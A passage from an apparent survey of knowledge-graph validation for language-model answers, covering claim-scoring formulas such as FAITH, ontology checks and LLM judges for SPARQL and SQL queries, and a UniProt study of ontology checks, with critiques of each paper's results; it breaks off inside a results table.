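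In *KGARevion* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the reasoner generates triples for each answer option in a multiple-choice medical question. A second copy of the model, trained on the graph to tell true triples from false ones, reviews them. It removes triples it classifies as false and sends them back for revision, but keeps any whose entities it can't find in the graph. The reasoner then answers from the remaining triples. Because the review is a prediction based on the graph's structure, it can accept a true fact that is missing from the graph, but it can also be wrong about a fact the graph contains.

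*ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared KGARevion with a system that first narrows the graph to a "region" of 15 triples for each part of the question, then lets the reasoner use only that region. Both systems used Llama 3.1 8B and the same medical graph, PrimeKG. The region-based system had an average accuracy of 54.2% on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 46.2% for KGARevion. On short written answers, it averaged 36.0%, compared with 31.5%.

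ReGraM also splits questions into parts and uses a different reviewer, so its gains can't all be attributed to the choice of region. Narrowing the graph to a region can also lower accuracy. On short answers to PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research for which PrimeKG has little relevant evidence, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 44.7%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to strict selection and cautious checking, which together left the reasoner with too few facts.

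### Scoring a claim by the path between its entities

In KGR, a language model makes the final decision on whether a claim fits the triples. FAITH uses a formula instead. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAITH to grade medical answers without a reference answer.

FAITH first uses GPT-4o to turn the answer into claims, each with two entities and a relation, such as *dry cough, symptom of, bronchiectasis*. It checks them against the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a graph that joins more than 200 medical vocabularies and holds 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships. UMLS helps a validator mainly by giving synonyms and spelling variants a shared identifier, so "haemoptysis" in an answer matches "Hemoptysis" in the graph. When an entity has no match, FAITH labels the claim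 "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score.

FAITH then finds the shortest path between the claim's two entities. The path may be a single triple or may pass through other entities. The score for the claim is:

score = S / [ Σ e^(100 × PR(entity)) / u + 1 / u(last relation) ]

- S is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The system computes it from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words.
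- The sum has one term for every entity between the two ends. PR is the entity's PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph.
- u measures how closely a relation on the path is associated with the claim's relation in the graph. Each entity in the sum uses the u of the relation that leads to it.

Suppose, for example, that every relation on the path fits the claim perfectly, so all values of S and u are 1. If one triple links the two entities directly, the sum is empty and the score is 1. If the path passes through one obscure entity with a PageRank near zero, the score is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If it passes instead through a hub with a PageRank of 0.01, the score is 1 / (2.72 + 1), or about 0.27. The penalty makes sense because a hub such as "disease" connects thousands of things that have little to do with each other.

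The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value is meant to indicate a contradiction. The sign depends entirely on S, which Zhou and colleagues introduced to separate relations such as "indication" and "contraindication", since a drug that treats a disease and one that makes it worse are both one step away from the disease in the graph. But embeddings often place opposites close together, because people use them in similar sentences, so the formula could give a dangerous claim a fairly good score.

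### How well FAITH agrees with doctors

To test the scores, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with at least five years of practice. Every clinician rated five answers, and at least two clinicians rated each answer. The answers covered 16 questions and came from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o or the official source.

FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they account for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.696² ≈ 0.48). All the other automatic measures did worse. BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, reached only 0.081.

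That is a good result for a formula, but the sample is small and may make the formula look better than it is. The clinicians consistently rated official answers highest, GPT-4o's next and Llama 3.1's lowest, so part of the correlation may come from telling these three sources apart, which is easier than telling a sound answer from a flawed one by the same model.

A validator also has to identify which claim is wrong. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated below full marks for factuality. FAITH's lowest-scoring claims matched their choices with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of cases, the marked claim was among the five with the lowest scores. This result is less impressive if the answers were short, since five random picks from ten claims would include the marked one half the time.

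The test closest to a working pipeline used FAITH to filter GPT-4o's answers to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system withheld the lowest-scoring 5% to 50% of answers. This raised accuracy among the remaining answers more than withholding the same share based on GPT-4o's own uncertainty. Because coverage was equal, the comparison tests how well each method identifies wrong answers. FAITH had the same advantage when a low score triggered a lookup in the graph instead of a refusal, though the benefit then comes from the new facts as well as the score.

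### Changing or damaging the graph

Zhou and colleagues repeated their main experiments with two other graphs, PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg. FAITH still ranked the five language models in the same order, but its performance changed with the graph. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is more factual might therefore be able to use a smaller graph. Deciding whether to trust a particular answer is harder, because a threshold that works with UMLS may not work with PrimeKG.

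FAITH was also tested with three damaged versions of UMLS: one with 20% of its edges deleted at random, one with 20% of its nodes and all their edges deleted, and one with 20% false edges inserted. Deleting nodes and inserting false edges made FAITH worse. The paper does not list edge deletion among the harmful changes.

The way FAITH searches the graph probably explains the difference. In a dense graph, removing one edge often leaves another short path between the same two entities, so the score changes little. Removing a node makes every claim about that entity unverifiable. A false edge may do the most damage because FAITH always takes the shortest path. If one wrong edge links two distant entities, FAITH will use it as evidence for any claim that connects them, even when several longer, correct paths exist.

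Filling gaps in a graph automatically could therefore make a validator of this kind less accurate if the process adds many false edges along with the true ones. However, the test used random damage, while errors in real graphs cluster in particular topics.

### Filtering candidate answers with a combined score

Some systems get several candidate answers and use the graph to discard the weak ones. In one such system, SGR (stepwise reasoning with external subgraph generation), a language model extracts the entities, relations and conditions from the question and arranges them in a schema, a plan of the facts needed. The system turns the schema into a query for Neo4j, a graph database, and the results become the candidates.

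Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Reasoning Enhancement for LLMs via External Subgraph Generation*, score each candidate as follows:

v = μδ + (1 − μ)γ

Here δ is the language model's confidence in the answer, and γ is the answer's consistency with the graph, meaning whether a valid path in the retrieved part of the graph leads to it. The weight μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between δ and γ. The system drops every candidate whose v is below a fixed threshold.

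With μ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6, both invented for illustration, a candidate that the model strongly favours (δ = 0.9) but that has little support in the graph (γ = 0.2) scores 0.55 and is rejected. A candidate with moderate confidence (δ = 0.5) and full support (γ = 1) scores 0.75 and is kept. This approach is attractive because a fluent wrong answer should score high on δ and low on γ.

However, γ may rarely vary, because the candidates come from a query on the same graph and each one usually has a path leading to it. If the query reverses the relation and asks for Bach's father instead of his children, the father's name still has a valid path, and only the model's confidence could reveal the mistake.

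The problem is explicit in an earlier version of the work, *SGR* (2026), which defines a path's consistency as the share of its triples that lie in the retrieved part of the graph. *SGR* also builds every path from triples in that part, so the share is always 100%. If γ is the same for all candidates, the formula ranks them by the model's confidence alone.

SGR scores well above a plain model. On ComplexWebQuestions, ChatGPT's first answer was correct for 38.8% of questions with chain of thought and 57.8% with SGR. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the 57.8% fell to 40.0% without the schema and to 43.1% without retrieval from Neo4j. None of these ablations removed only the validation step. Removing retrieval also removed validation, because there were no graph results left to check.

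The paper's revision history is another reason not to credit the formula. *A Stepwise-Enhanced Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGR in December 2025 and described validation only in words: the system accepts candidates that fit the schema and reasons further about the rest. The May 2026 version turned this into a yes-or-no test, and the June version added the weighted score. The ablation figures are identical in all three versions, so either the researchers described one unchanged system in three ways, or they changed the validator without rerunning the tests. Either way, the published scores are no evidence that weighing confidence against graph consistency improves the answers.

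### Checking facts for only some questions

DTKG, the system whose developers re-ran KGR, first appeared in October 2025. Its premise is that claim checking suits only some questions. "Who is older, Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos?" depends on two separate facts, and an error in one does not affect the search for the other. "Where was the CEO of Microsoft born?" requires a chain of lookups, because the system must identify the CEO before it can look up the birthplace.

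A language model with six examples in its prompt sorts the questions into these two types. It was right on 91.5% of 200 questions that the researchers labelled by hand.

When a question depends on separate facts, DTKG works much like KGR. It splits a draft answer into claims, links the subject of each to Wikidata and ranks the triples around it. The ranking combines a quick comparison of embeddings with the score from a slower model that reads the claim and triple together. DTKG keeps the claims that match the best triples and rewrites the others. For questions that need a chain of facts, it explores paths of up to three relations from the question's main entity and generates an answer from the best ones, without checking a draft.

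With Llama 3 8B, DTKG scored 0 to 4.3 points higher on exact match than plain chain of thought across six question sets. Wang and colleagues also report semantic accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if a similarity model scores it close enough to the reference. On MuSiQue, DTKG scored 18.5% on exact match and 83.0% on semantic accuracy. Differences in wording explain some of the gap, but it is so wide that semantic accuracy probably counts some wrong answers as correct too.

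DTKG's ablations test question sorting, triple ranking and the removal of irrelevant triples. None of them removes only the check while keeping the draft, so we can't attribute DTKG's gains to validation.

The nearest substitute is a version that sends every question through the fact-checking branch. The table compares this version with plain chain of thought, using the same reasoner for both. Each cell lists exact match, then semantic accuracy.

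| Question set | Chain of thought | Fact checking for every question | Full DTKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.6 / 81.0 | 35.6 / 83.5 | 38.2 / 85.8 |
| Mintaka | 66.6 / 90.5 | 62.3 / 91.5 | 67.6 / 93.9 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 42.0 / 83.5 | 40.5 / 86.0 | 46.3 / 90.0 |
| QALD-10 | 50.0 / 82.0 | 49.5 / 83.5 | 50.0 / 85.0 |

Fact checking alone never beats chain of thought on exact match, and on Mintaka it scores 4.3 points lower. On semantic accuracy it scores between 1.0 and 2.5 points higher. One explanation is that rewriting makes answers longer or changes their wording, which lowers exact match. Another is that the check corrupts some correct answers and the similarity model doesn't detect the errors. Only counts of fixed and corrupted answers could distinguish these explanations.

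One of the other ablations looks wrong. When DTKG sends each question to a random branch, its score should on average be midway between the scores of the two branches. The branches reach 83.5% and 85.5% semantic accuracy on HotpotQA, so random sorting should give about 84.5%. Wang and colleagues report 73.0% and take the drop as proof that sorting matters. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 11 points, so something else probably changed in that run.

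DTKG's remaining errors resemble KGR's. Wang and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers and attributed 57 to insufficient information, often on counting questions, which need every relevant triple. In another 15, the system chose the wrong entity at the first step and built the rest of the chain on it. Some answers gave a fact from the wrong period, an error that a simple comparison of triples can't detect. When asked who ran a company in 2010, DTKG sometimes named the current chief executive because its ranking did not always use the dates that Wikidata attaches to such facts.

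The missing paired test of the validator would require little extra work, because the fact-checking branch already starts with a complete draft that the researchers could score.

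## Checking the query that produced the answer

When the reasoner writes a SPARQL query and the graph supplies the answer, the validator can inspect the query instead of the prose.

This design suits questions about private records, such as how much an insurer paid out last month. A language model won't have learned that figure in training, but it may be able to write a query that retrieves it if it is given a description of how the insurer organises its data.

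### Why a query can run and still be wrong

A query can be well formed but retrieve the wrong information. This mistake is harder to notice than a syntax error, which the database reports, or an empty result, which at least looks suspicious. Orzechowski and colleagues give the example of answering "Who founded Dublin?" with a query for everyone born in Dublin, which returns a plausible list of people with no sign of the mistake.

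Running the query on the data at hand can also miss an error. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027) point out in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* that mistakes in handling duplicates or empty fields may not show up on one particular database. The query would then return the right rows until the data changed.

A validator can test the query against the graph's ontology, or judge whether the query and the question mean the same thing. Comparing the query with a correct one would be the surest test, but a user who had a correct query would not need the reasoner.

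### Testing a query against the ontology

Allemang and Sequeda (2024) introduced the Ontology-based Query Check, which applies fixed rules without a language model, in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*. They tried it on an insurance database that software presents as a knowledge graph. GPT-4 wrote a SPARQL query from the ontology and a question.

The main rules use the domain and range that an ontology can declare for a relation. The domain is the class of its allowed subjects, and the range is the class of its allowed objects. In the insurance ontology, `soldByAgent` links a policy to the agent who sold it, so its domain is Policy and its range is Agent.

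Suppose a user asks for all the policies that an agent sold, and GPT-4 writes this query, in which `a` means "is an instance of":

```
SELECT ?policy
WHERE { ?agent :soldByAgent ?policy . ?agent a :Agent . }
```

The query swaps the agent and the policy, so it looks for agents that policies have sold. To find the error, the check extracts the query's triples and replaces each variable with a placeholder name, which produces a small graph. It then applies a set of rules, each written as a SPARQL query that searches this graph and the ontology for a conflict. Here the domain rule finds an Agent as the subject of a relation whose domain is Policy. The ontology does not list agents as a kind of policy, so the check flags an error.

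The other rules work in much the same way:

- Range. The object of a relation must belong to the relation's range. In this ontology a claim is against a "policy coverage detail", which in turn has a policy. Language models often skip the middle step and link the claim straight to the policy.
- Double domain. If one thing is the subject of two relations, their domains must be the same, or one must be a subclass of the other. This rule can find a conflict even when the query never states what type the thing is. Similar rules cover a thing that is the object of two relations, or the object of one and the subject of another.
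- Undeclared property. Every relation in the query must exist in the ontology, apart from a few standard ones.
- Output. Two rules flag queries that return an internal identifier when the user needs a name or a number.

The double-domain rule accounted for 37% of all rule uses, while the plain domain rule, which catches the swapped agent, accounted for less than 5%. The output rules made up 30%. Their flags are useful to a business user but concern the form of the answer more than its meaning.

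The double-domain rule also rests on the weakest assumption. Ontologies seldom list every pair of classes that cannot overlap, so the check assumes that two classes share no members unless one is a subclass of the other. If a film ontology gives "directed" the domain Director and "wrote" the domain Writer, a correct query for people who have done both would fail the check. Allemang and Sequeda acknowledge that the formal meaning of an ontology does not guarantee this closed-world reading, though they consider it close to how people use ontologies in practice. Similarly, the undeclared-property rule will flag a correct query for the population of Dublin if the graph records city populations but its ontology never declares that relation.

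The rules can also miss errors. They ignore filters, so a query for claims from the wrong year passes. The query for people born in Dublin also passes, because it makes sense as a query even though it answers a different question.

Rules can instead come from the question. *PV-SQL* (2026) describes a system for SQL, the query language of ordinary databases. It extracts constraints from the question by pattern matching, checks the query against them and repairs it if it fails. On BIRD, a standard set of database questions, the system was 7.8 points more accurate than another repair method. It also probes the database for information, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

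### Repairing the query

Each rule in the Ontology-based Query Check has a template for an error message. For the swapped query, the message reads that the relation "has domain :Policy, but its subject ?agent is a :Agent". The system sends GPT-4 the faulty query and the list of messages, asks for a rewrite, and runs the same check on the new query. If the query still fails after three repairs, the system returns "unknown" without running it.

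The repair prompt contains neither the question nor the ontology. Allemang and Sequeda reason that the check has already used the ontology and that the faulty query reflects the question. This seems sound for a swapped relation, where the error message identifies almost exactly what to change. It is riskier when GPT-4 misread the question in writing the first query, because it cannot compare its rewrite with the question and could satisfy every rule while moving further from what the user asked.

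### The gain with GPT-4

Allemang and Sequeda ran the system repeatedly on each of 43 benchmark questions about insurance. With the check and repairs, 72.55% of answers were correct, 8% were "unknown" and 19.44% were wrong. The tests used GPT-4, which is now an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still cite them as evidence that ontology checks work.

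The table compares them with an earlier run without the check, which Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) reported in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. That run used the same benchmark and basic prompt. "Few tables" means the answer needs at most four database tables. All figures are percentages of answers.

| Questions | Correct, earlier run without check | Correct and passed at once | Correct after repairs | Unknown | Wrong |
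|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.2 | 42.88 | 72.55 | 8 | 19.44 |
| Simple, few tables | 71.1 | 51.19 | 76.67 | 12.87 | 10.46 |
| Complex, few tables | 66.9 | 69.76 | 75.10 | 6.02 | 18.88 |
| Simple, many tables | 35.7 | 17.20 | 76.33 | 3.45 | 20.21 |
| Complex, many tables | 38.5 | 28.17 | 60.62 | 8.40 | 30.97 |

Allemang and Sequeda describe an increase of 29.67 points, from 42.88% to 72.55%. But the lower figure counts only correct queries that passed the check on the first try. It leaves out correct queries that the check flagged, even though a system without the check would have run them. If GPT-4 then rewrote such a query and the new version was also correct, the answer counted as a successful repair, although the original query was already correct.

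The earlier run, with 54.2% accuracy, is a fairer baseline. The gain over it is about 18 points, and the share of wrong answers falls from 45.8% to 19.44%. If GPT-4's first queries were equally good in both runs, the check must have flagged correct queries on about 11% of the questions, a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

But the first queries were probably not equally good in the two runs. On complex questions with few tables, 69.76% of answers in the later run were correct and passed the check at once, while only 66.9% of all answers in the earlier run were correct. The later run therefore started from better queries on these questions, and the check can have added at most 5.3 of the 8.2 points between the runs. For the other types of question, the difference between runs could make the check look better or worse than it is.

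The gain on questions with many tables is harder to dismiss. Accuracy on the simple questions in this group rose from 35.7% to 76.33%. Their queries follow long chains of relations, where GPT-4 often skipped a step or reversed a relation, and the rules target both errors. On simple questions with few tables, the check mostly turned wrong answers into "unknown". The share of wrong answers fell by about 18 points compared with the earlier run, but the share of correct ones rose by less than six.

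The researchers designed the rules after studying GPT-4's errors on this benchmark and then tested them on the same benchmark, so the rules may fit other questions less well. They did not test whether simply asking the model to re-check its query would produce some of the same repairs. Sequeda and colleagues also note that each table in the test database held only a couple of rows. With so little data, a wrong query can return the right answer by luck.

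Allemang and Sequeda also had a commercial interest in the result. Both worked at data.world, whose product for questioning business data includes the check and the repair step. They concluded that higher accuracy requires investment in ontologies and knowledge graphs, which is also an argument for buying that product. Orzechowski and colleagues later tested ontology checks on a protein database and found that the published ontology's flags on real answers were only marginally more precise than random flags.

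### Asking a language model whether the query fits

Checking a query against an ontology cannot reveal that it retrieves births when the question is about founders, but a language model given both the question and the query might detect the mismatch.

Gashkov, Eltsova and colleagues (2025) tested this check as a filter in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Judges for SPARQL Query Correctness*. They took the top query that each of two existing systems, QAnswer and MST5, produced for questions about Wikidata in English, German and Spanish. A language model received the question, the query and the names behind the query's numeric codes. The names matter because they can reveal a wrong query. One question was about who wrote *The Interpretation of Dreams*, and the names showed that the query searched for books by someone called Stanley Deser. The model judged whether the query and the question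 were "identical", and a "no" removed the answer.

The published counts give a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for every model. These are the results for English, where 29.7% of QAnswer's queries and 47.4% of MST5's were correct before filtering:

| Validator | Catch rate, QAnswer | False-alarm rate, QAnswer | Catch rate, MST5 | False-alarm rate, MST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 84.7% | 13.1% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
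| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.6% | 13.8% | 75.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.8% | 56.2% | 85.6% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering QAnswer's answers with Mistral Large raised their accuracy from 29.7% to 70.6%, but kept answers to only 37% of the questions QAnswer had answered. The filter removed 261 wrong answers and 17 correct ones, which is a good tradeoff for most purposes.

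Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4 all had a lower catch rate and a higher false-alarm rate on MST5, the more accurate system. DeepSeek-R1 7B rejected nearly everything from both systems. The two rates therefore depend on the reasoner as well as the validator, and a developer who measures them on a weak reasoner may see worse rates after switching to a better one.

Gashkov and colleagues report that every model they tried improved the answers, but this depends on their scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for no answer. QAnswer began with a negative total because most of its answers were wrong, so withholding every answer would have raised it to zero. DeepSeek-R1 7B nearly did this in English, rejecting all 130 correct queries and 307 of the 308 wrong ones. Its score rose by 57.5% of the greatest possible improvement, although users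 would have received only one answer, which was wrong.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of these false alarms. A query and a question are never literally identical, and the researchers tried only one version of the prompt.

Because the filter looked only at the top query, it could remove wrong answers but never supply a correct one. QAnswer can provide up to 60 candidates per question, so a filter could in principle reject one and move on to the next. *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) evaluates a related approach on ordinary databases. A trained model scores several candidate queries, and the system runs the highest-scoring one. This approach was more accurate than majority voting on both benchmarks. The gains were moderate but consistent across models, and larger on difficult questions.

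### Training a model to match queries with questions

*Q-NL Verifier* describes a small model trained only to score, from 0 to 1, how well the meaning of a query matches that of a question. Such a model takes less compute to run than a large general one.

Language models are better at describing a query in words than at writing a query from a question, so the researchers created the training data by having GPT-4o turn existing queries into questions. For each query, GPT-4o also wrote a second question that was almost the same as the first but had a clearly different meaning. This second question is more useful than a random wrong one, which would mention different people and places, so the verifier could reject it without learning anything about the relations.

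To test the verifier, the researchers checked 300 queries by hand, each with questions from four language models and from the crowd workers who wrote the original dataset. The published rates for the better version of the verifier imply roughly these counts:

| Who wrote the question | Wrong pairs caught | Correct pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 7B | 103 of 117 | 40 of 183 |
| Crowd workers | 94 of 120 | 76 of 180 |
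| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 of 36 | 8 of 264 |
| o1-mini | 10 of 18 | 14 of 282 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 9 | 15 of 291 |

The verifier caught 88% of the errors on Llama's questions and about a third of those on GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o's had only nine errors, too few for a precise catch rate. Its flags on Llama's questions were usually right. On GPT-4o's questions, it wrongly flagged only 5% of the correct pairs, but almost every pair was correct, so about five out of six flags were false alarms.

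Some false alarms came from unusual wording. GPT-4o and the other writers received descriptions of the entities as well as their names, and sometimes used a phrase from the description. The verifier received only the names and gave one such correct question a score of 0.04. The verifier also missed errors about facts that carry extra details, such as the date a marriage ended, and often gave these mistakes high scores. For example, Gemini turned a query about when the singer Alla Pugacheva's marriage to Mykolas Orbakas ended into a question about the relationship between Orbakas and Pugacheva's spouse.

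The researchers propose using the verifier to catch bad queries in a live system, but they did not test this and instead used the verifier to clean training data. GPT-4o-mini translated 43% of questions into correct queries when given only a few examples. It reached 88% after training on 500 of the generated pairs, and 89% after training on 500 pairs the verifier had approved. The verifier therefore accounts for at most one point of the 46-point improvement.

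### Checking a query in parts

Long queries are hard for both people and models to judge at a glance. Zhang, Roy and Yang's DecoVal (November 2026, ahead of journal publication) splits a query into smaller queries called blocks, which together do exactly what the original did, including its mistakes. A language model writes a sub-question for each block without seeing the block's code, and the validator judges whether the sub-question matches the block. If any block fails, DecoVal rejects the whole query. The system works on SQL and ordinary databases, but the same idea could apply to SPARQL.

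In one of the researchers' examples, the question is how much yearly revenue comes from small orders, meaning orders for less than 20% of the average quantity for the same part. Suppose the query instead uses the average over all parts. The threshold looks reasonable to someone reading the whole query, but someone reading the block that should calculate it for a given part can see that the block never takes a part as input.

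Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but each extra judgment is another chance to make a mistake. DecoVal picks the split with the highest value of:

score = e^(−μn) × F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

Here n is the number of different blocks, μ is a small penalty for each judgment, and F is an estimate of how reliably the validator will judge a block. F falls when a block goes over set limits, such as two joins (steps that combine tables) or 150 tokens of code. A block with four joins is 100% over the two-join limit, which halves its F. F also falls when a block means little on its own or has little to do with the question.

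The main test used 305 difficult business questions. An existing system running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote one query for each, and only 62 of the 305 were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was the validator for these results:

| Method | Wrong queries caught, of 243 | Correct queries rejected, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, judged once | 61 (25.1%) | 6 |
| Whole query, judged several times | 83 (34.2%) | 6 |
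| DecoVal | 97 (39.9%) | 8 |
| Trial run on invented data, whole query | 188 (77.4%) | 33 |
| Trial run on invented data, each block | 220 (90.5%) | 46 |

The second row is a control for extra computation. The validator judges the whole query as many times as DecoVal has blocks, and a single rejection is enough to reject the query. Repeated judgment alone accounts for 22 of the 36 additional errors that DecoVal caught, which leaves 14 attributable to splitting the query.

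In the last two rows, a language model makes up a small database and the answer the query should return, and the system runs the query on that database. This catches far more errors, but it also rejects more than half of the correct queries, and nearly three quarters of them when the system tests each block separately.

Splitting may help other validators even less. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, smaller blocks raised the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by similar amounts, so the average of the catch rate and the share of correct queries accepted stayed within three points however finely DecoVal divided the query. Splitting seems to have made these two validators stricter but not much better at telling correct queries from incorrect ones.

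Some errors are also easier to see in the whole query. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 13 errors in whole queries that it missed when checking them block by block. In one case, an early step kept rows with missing values, and a later step turned each of them into an extra row in the result. DecoVal had put the two steps in separate blocks, and each looked correct on its own.

People benefited more clearly. Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one whole query and one that DecoVal had split into blocks. They caught the error in 4 of 11 attempts with whole queries and in 10 of 11 with blocks, and they accepted every correct query either way. The study used only four different wrong queries, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Judging a wrong query typically took about 15 minutes with blocks and eight without.

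The researchers evaluated DecoVal's verdicts but did not use them to repair queries, so the number of correct answers could not rise. Using DecoVal as a filter would have increased accuracy from 20% of all queries to about 27% of those it accepted. More than 90% of its rejections were right, mostly because four in five queries were wrong. If the reasoner were right 95% of the time and DecoVal still rejected the same proportions of wrong and correct queries, only about one in seven rejections would be right.

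## A controlled test of ontology checks on a protein database

UniProt is a public database of protein sequences and what biologists know about them. An expert curator evaluates the information in every entry of its reviewed section, Swiss-Prot (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, *UniProt*, 2024). UniProt also publishes a curated ontology that defines what kinds of things many of the relations in its knowledge graph can connect. The database is well suited to an ontology check because specialists maintain both the data and the rules.

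In October 2026, Orzechowski and colleagues used Swiss-Prot to test whether such a check finds wrong answers and whether acting on its flags helps. They preregistered their main comparisons, fixing the claims, statistical tests and margins before running any test question, so they could not pick the most flattering comparisons afterwards. The preregistered claims apply only to UniProt, and they label everything else exploratory, including the catch rates on real answers.

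### Questions, reasoners and retries

The researchers generated 210 test questions from seven templates. Seventy needed a single lookup, and 140 needed several facts, a filter or a calculation such as a count. The researchers paired each question with a SPARQL query whose result served as the correct answer. They also ran plausible alternative readings of each question against the graph. If a reading changed the answer, they either specified the intended reading in the question or excluded the question.

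Seven models acted as reasoners: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attempted every question three times and could query the graph several times before submitting an answer. Of the 4,410 attempts, 3,383 produced an answer with a query that the checks could examine. The published rates imply that 523 of these answers were wrong and 2,860 correct.

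A flag triggered one retry. The reasoner resumed its conversation with the same tools, was told that its earlier answer had been set aside, and gave a final answer. A retry that produced no answer counted as wrong.

The questions were easy for the best models. The researchers had made the harder templates more difficult, aiming for Sonnet to get 50% to 80% of those questions right during development. On the test questions, Sonnet's accuracy was 95.6% without any ontology. Sonnet and Haiku each gave fewer than 30 wrong answers, so their individual catch rates are very uncertain.

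### Three ways to get an ontology

The study compared three sources of ontology, using the same software to turn each one into checks.

- Curated. The researchers used UniProt's own ontology exactly as published, since that is what a developer would download.
- Data-derived. A program counted which classes of things each relation connects in the graph. The resulting ontology allows a combination only if it occurs at least five times.
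- Model-written. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an ontology from the same counts and a sample of entries. It did this three times, because a model may write something different each time.

A model might have seen UniProt's ontology in training and reproduce it. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) documents this kind of recall in a model that was asked to query an imaginary graph and wrote the correct Wikidata identifier instead of the one in the prompt. In the UniProt study, Sonnet wrote an exactly correct query from memory for 53.7% of the test questions, without access to the graph. Orzechowski and colleagues therefore had Opus write three more ontologies from a summary in which meaningless names replaced the real identifiers.

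The checks test whether each relation in the query connects the right kinds of things, and whether the ontology declares every class and relation the query uses. They also look up the types of the things the query retrieves and apply the same rules to them. Like the Ontology-based Query Check, they treat the ontology as a closed world. If there is too little evidence to decide, a check returns "unknown" and does not trigger a retry.

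### What the checks caught

The table gives the share of answers that each check flagged. The last two columns show a separate test on queries that the researchers had damaged on purpose, with undamaged queries for comparison.

| Check | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Damaged queries | Undamaged queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query returned nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
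| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Model-written, version 1 | 6.7% | 3.2% | 54.5% | 1.2% |
| Model-written, version 2 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.3% |
| Model-written, version 3 | 43.4% | 24.3% | 69.6% | 29.4% |
| Model-written from masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55–56% | 1.2–1.3% |

The curated check flagged less than a fifth of the wrong answers, and it flagged correct answers at almost the same rate. Of its 579 flags, 480 fell on correct answers, so 17.1% were right, compared with 15.5% for flags placed at random. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the result doesn't show that the curated check was better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

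Flags from the data-derived ontology were more reliable (29.9% were correct), but the check found only 43 of the 523 wrong answers. Checks with the masked ontologies gave similar results and found even fewer wrong answers.

Model-written ontologies varied widely, even when the same model followed the same instructions. Of three ontologies produced this way, two caught fewer than one in ten wrong answers, while the third caught 43.4% but also flagged nearly a quarter of the correct ones. Weaker models wrote worse ontologies. Those by DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 flagged about 60% of undamaged queries on average, compared with 10.3% for the ones Opus wrote from real names.

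### Why artificial errors are easier to catch

The damaged queries made it possible to test the checks on far more errors than the reasoners made. The researchers introduced 9,753 faults that changed the answer. Some used a nonexistent identifier, some swapped a class, relation or entity for one of a different type, and others changed the query's meaning, for instance by asking for the largest value instead of the smallest.

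Every ontology caught a much larger share of these artificial faults than of real errors. One reason is that 79.2% of the faulty queries returned nothing, which a developer can notice without an ontology. Real reasoners try something else when a query returns nothing, so only 2.5% of their wrong answers came from such queries. Empty results don't explain the whole gap, because among faults whose queries still returned results, the curated check caught 54.3% and the data-derived check 62.1%, both far above their rates on real answers. Most of the artificial faults broke type rules, unlike most of the reasoners' mistakes.

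The check based on the data-derived ontology caught more of the artificial faults, but the one based on the curated ontology caught more than twice as many of the real errors. A developer who compared them only on artificial faults would have picked the check that caught fewer of the real errors.

The preregistered comparisons of the checks used the artificial test. With every question weighted equally, the curated ontology flagged undamaged queries 8.6 percentage points more often than the data-derived one and 15.7 points more often than the masked ones. Both differences exceeded the preset five-point margin. The data-derived check also caught 22.3 points more of the type swaps.

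The design of the last comparison favoured the data-derived ontology. The researchers chose the swaps using the same counts that this ontology was built from, so most of them produced combinations absent from the data. For swaps between more closely related items, the difference shrank to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance. The false-alarm comparison also favoured the data-derived ontology, since it can't flag any single pattern that occurs often enough in the graph. But a developer would have the same advantage, because the data is available when the system is built.

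### What happened to the answers

On UniProt, the check did no net harm, even though it flagged answers almost at random and most answers were correct. Retries after curated flags fixed 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and corrupted only 1.0% of the flagged correct ones. The table gives the counts implied by the published rates.

| Source of flags | Fixed | Corrupted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
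| Curated ontology, specific message | 28 of 99 | 5 of 480 | +23 |
| Curated ontology, plain request | 20 of 99 | 1 of 480 | +19 |
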